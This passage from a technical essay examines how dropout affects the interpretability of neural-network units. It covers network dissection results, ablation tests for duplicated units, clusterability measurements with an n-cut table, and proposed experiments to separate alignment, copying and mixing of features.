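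Bau and colleagues compared networks with and without dropout, but their results are not enough to calculate D. They removed dropout from the fully connected layers of their scene network and scored conv5 again. Without dropout, conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. The network's accuracy was 49.2%, compared with about 50.0% for three repeat runs with dropout. They trained only one network without dropout and did not report its score after a rotation.

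Even if repeated, this experiment would be a weak test of whether dropout affects the basis. In the standard AlexNet design, dropout acts on the outputs of the fully connected layers. If the pooled channels of conv5 are rotated and the next layer's weights are rotated to match, those outputs and their noise do not change, so the noise singles out no axes in conv5. Dropout in later layers may well change which features earlier layers learn, as the shift from textures to objects suggests, but that is different from aligning features with the axes.

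The comparison also included a network with batch normalization at every convolutional layer, which had far fewer detectors despite slightly higher accuracy (50.5%). Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization whitens the activations, making it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. This explanation is doubtful, because standard batch normalization rescales each channel separately and does not remove correlations between channels. Like ReLU, batch normalization singles out the channel axes. If it caused the drop in detectors, it is a practical example of an operation that privileges a basis while making units harder to interpret.

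When dropout creates copies of a channel, it can also lower the score even if every channel is easy to interpret, because ten channels that detect dogs count as one concept. Reporting the total number of detectors as well would reveal this. If dropout lowered the number of different concepts but not the total number of detectors, copying would be a better explanation than mixing.

### Removing units

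An interpretability score measures what a unit responds to, and the network may not use that response. As Shi and colleagues note, a feature can be easy to describe in words without affecting the output. Removing a unit tests directly whether the network uses it, but the total loss is often too coarse a measure.

Suppose a two-unit linear layer stores two orthogonal features, each with a mean square of 1, and reconstructs them exactly. If the features lie on the axes, removing a unit destroys one feature and leaves the other intact, so the total squared error is 1. If they lie at 45 degrees, each feature has an error of 1/2, and the total is again 1. An analyst can therefore distinguish the two arrangements by recording the error for each feature, or for each class in a classifier, but not from the total alone.

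When units are copies of each other, the error from removing them grows with the square of the number removed. If ten identical units each supply a tenth of an output with mean square 1, removing k of them causes a mean squared error of (k/10)², which is 0.01 for one unit, 0.25 for five and 1 for all ten. For units whose activations are uncorrelated, the errors add, so removing five units causes about five times as much error as removing one. Quadratic growth therefore suggests copies. Removing units one at a time from the intact network would miss this growth and make all ten copies look unimportant.

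An analyst studying channel dropout should remove a channel at every position. When the dropout is applied before average pooling and a linear readout, the penalty depends only on each channel's pooled value, so two channels can act as copies even if they respond at different places in the image. Comparing their activation maps could miss such a pair.

### Clusters of neurons

Dropout might also affect how units are connected. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each neuron or channel as a point in a graph and the size of the weight between two of them as the strength of their connection. They divided the graph into 12 clusters and computed the share of each cluster's connection weight that led outside it. The sum of these shares is the n-cut, and a lower n-cut means the network splits more cleanly into groups.

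Uneven weights can lower the n-cut by themselves, so Filan and colleagues also computed it for 50 copies of each network with each layer's weights shuffled. The table gives averages over five networks, each with 90% of its weights pruned. The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and used a dropout rate of 0.5.

| Network and task | No dropout | Dropout | No dropout, shuffled | Dropout, shuffled |
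|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 8.88 | 8.35 | 9.18 | 9.25 |
| Fully connected, clothing | 8.69 | 8.11 | 9.03 | 9.13 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 10.46 | 10.27 | 10.03 | 10.07 |
| Small convolutional, clothing | 10.38 | 9.97 | 10.06 | 9.95 |
| VGG (larger convolutional), small photographs | 8.13 | 6.34 | 3.60 | 7.98 |

Dropout lowered the n-cut of the pruned networks in every row. The average share of weight leaving a cluster fell from 74% to 70% in the fully connected digit networks and from 68% to 53% in VGG. But the small convolutional networks were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, with or without dropout. Before pruning, dropout lowered the n-cut of the digit networks only from 10.02 to 9.97, and it raised that of VGG from 8.19 to 8.84.

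An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), explains that this result was unexpected because dropout should encourage each neuron to rely on many neurons in the previous layer, which would seem to blur the boundaries between clusters. If dropout produces copies of a unit, however, those copies connect to the same neighbours and could fall into the same cluster. Features that align with single units could also produce clusters if each unit depends on only a few others. Merging units with nearly identical incoming weights and recomputing the n-cut would help to decide between these explanations.

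The shuffled VGG networks may be more informative about load. Their n-cut was 3.60 without dropout and 7.98 with it. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their sizes, so this difference suggests that connection strengths were much more uneven without dropout. That fits dropout's tendency to equalize units, but connection strength is not the same as a unit's load, and the fully connected networks show almost no such difference.

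Dropout noise alone did not create clusters. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 random images with random labels, which the networks could not learn. After pruning, these networks were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, with or without dropout. With 3,000 random images, all ten networks without dropout memorized the labels and were more clustered than every shuffled copy. Only six of the ten dropout networks were more clustered than every shuffled copy, and their average training accuracy was 21%. Dropout's effect on clustering therefore depends on what the network learns, which is another reason to match accuracy before comparing noise schemes.

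### More recent measurements

In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) looked for groups of units that jointly affect the output. They reduced each unit to on (1) or off (−1). For each subset of units, they multiplied these states together and measured how closely the product matched the output over the activation patterns that occur in the data. A close match for a single unit means its state is informative alone, while a close match for a group means the combination matters. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the representation appeared much less distributed with dropout than without it.

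This is ambiguous evidence for alignment because the method discards a group of units if fewer units could explain the same pattern. If dropout makes five copies of a unit, the method reports one and counts the rest as redundancy. A representation can therefore look less distributed either because features have moved onto single units or because each feature has been copied onto several. Reing and colleagues also measured redundancy as a function of dropout, and both measurements are needed to distinguish these cases.

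Bereska and colleagues cite Marshall and Kirchner (2024), who concluded instead that dropout makes single units more polysemantic by forcing features to spread over several units. Both findings could be true if the units respond to several features but switch on and off in simple patterns. Testing both measures on the same networks would show whether the findings conflict.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, provide tools that could help. They collect the image patches that activate a unit most strongly, convert them to vectors with a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space, and average the vectors. They use these representations to measure clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy separately. Copies of an easily interpreted unit should score high on clarity and redundancy,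 while units that mix features should score high on polysemanticity.

Reing et al. and Bereska et al. varied only ordinary dropout, so they did not test the differences between the rows of the prediction table. Testing those differences would require training the same network under several schemes at the same λ and applying the same measures to each.

### Where the three views disagree

A drop in interpretability after rotating a ReLU layer does not favor any of the three views, because all three are consistent with the activation function singling out the axes. A drop in the number of features under dropout also does not distinguish alignment from spreading.

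The sign of D is more useful, because it should be positive if dropout aligns features with units and negative if dropout spreads features by mixing them. Copying should reduce the number of different concepts detected while leaving the total number of detectors roughly the same, and the harm from removing units should grow faster than the number removed. In a linear layer, the orientation test can also distinguish alignment from mixing without an interpretability score, but it has to cover both low and high dropout rates because the toy results differed between them.

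The view that dropout matters little is about the size of its effect relative to the optimizer's, so a nonzero D would not refute it. To test this view, an analyst would change the noise and the optimizer separately in the same network and compare their effects on the same measure. He et al. did this, but they measured how far activity concentrates in a few units, which does not measure whether those units became easier to interpret.
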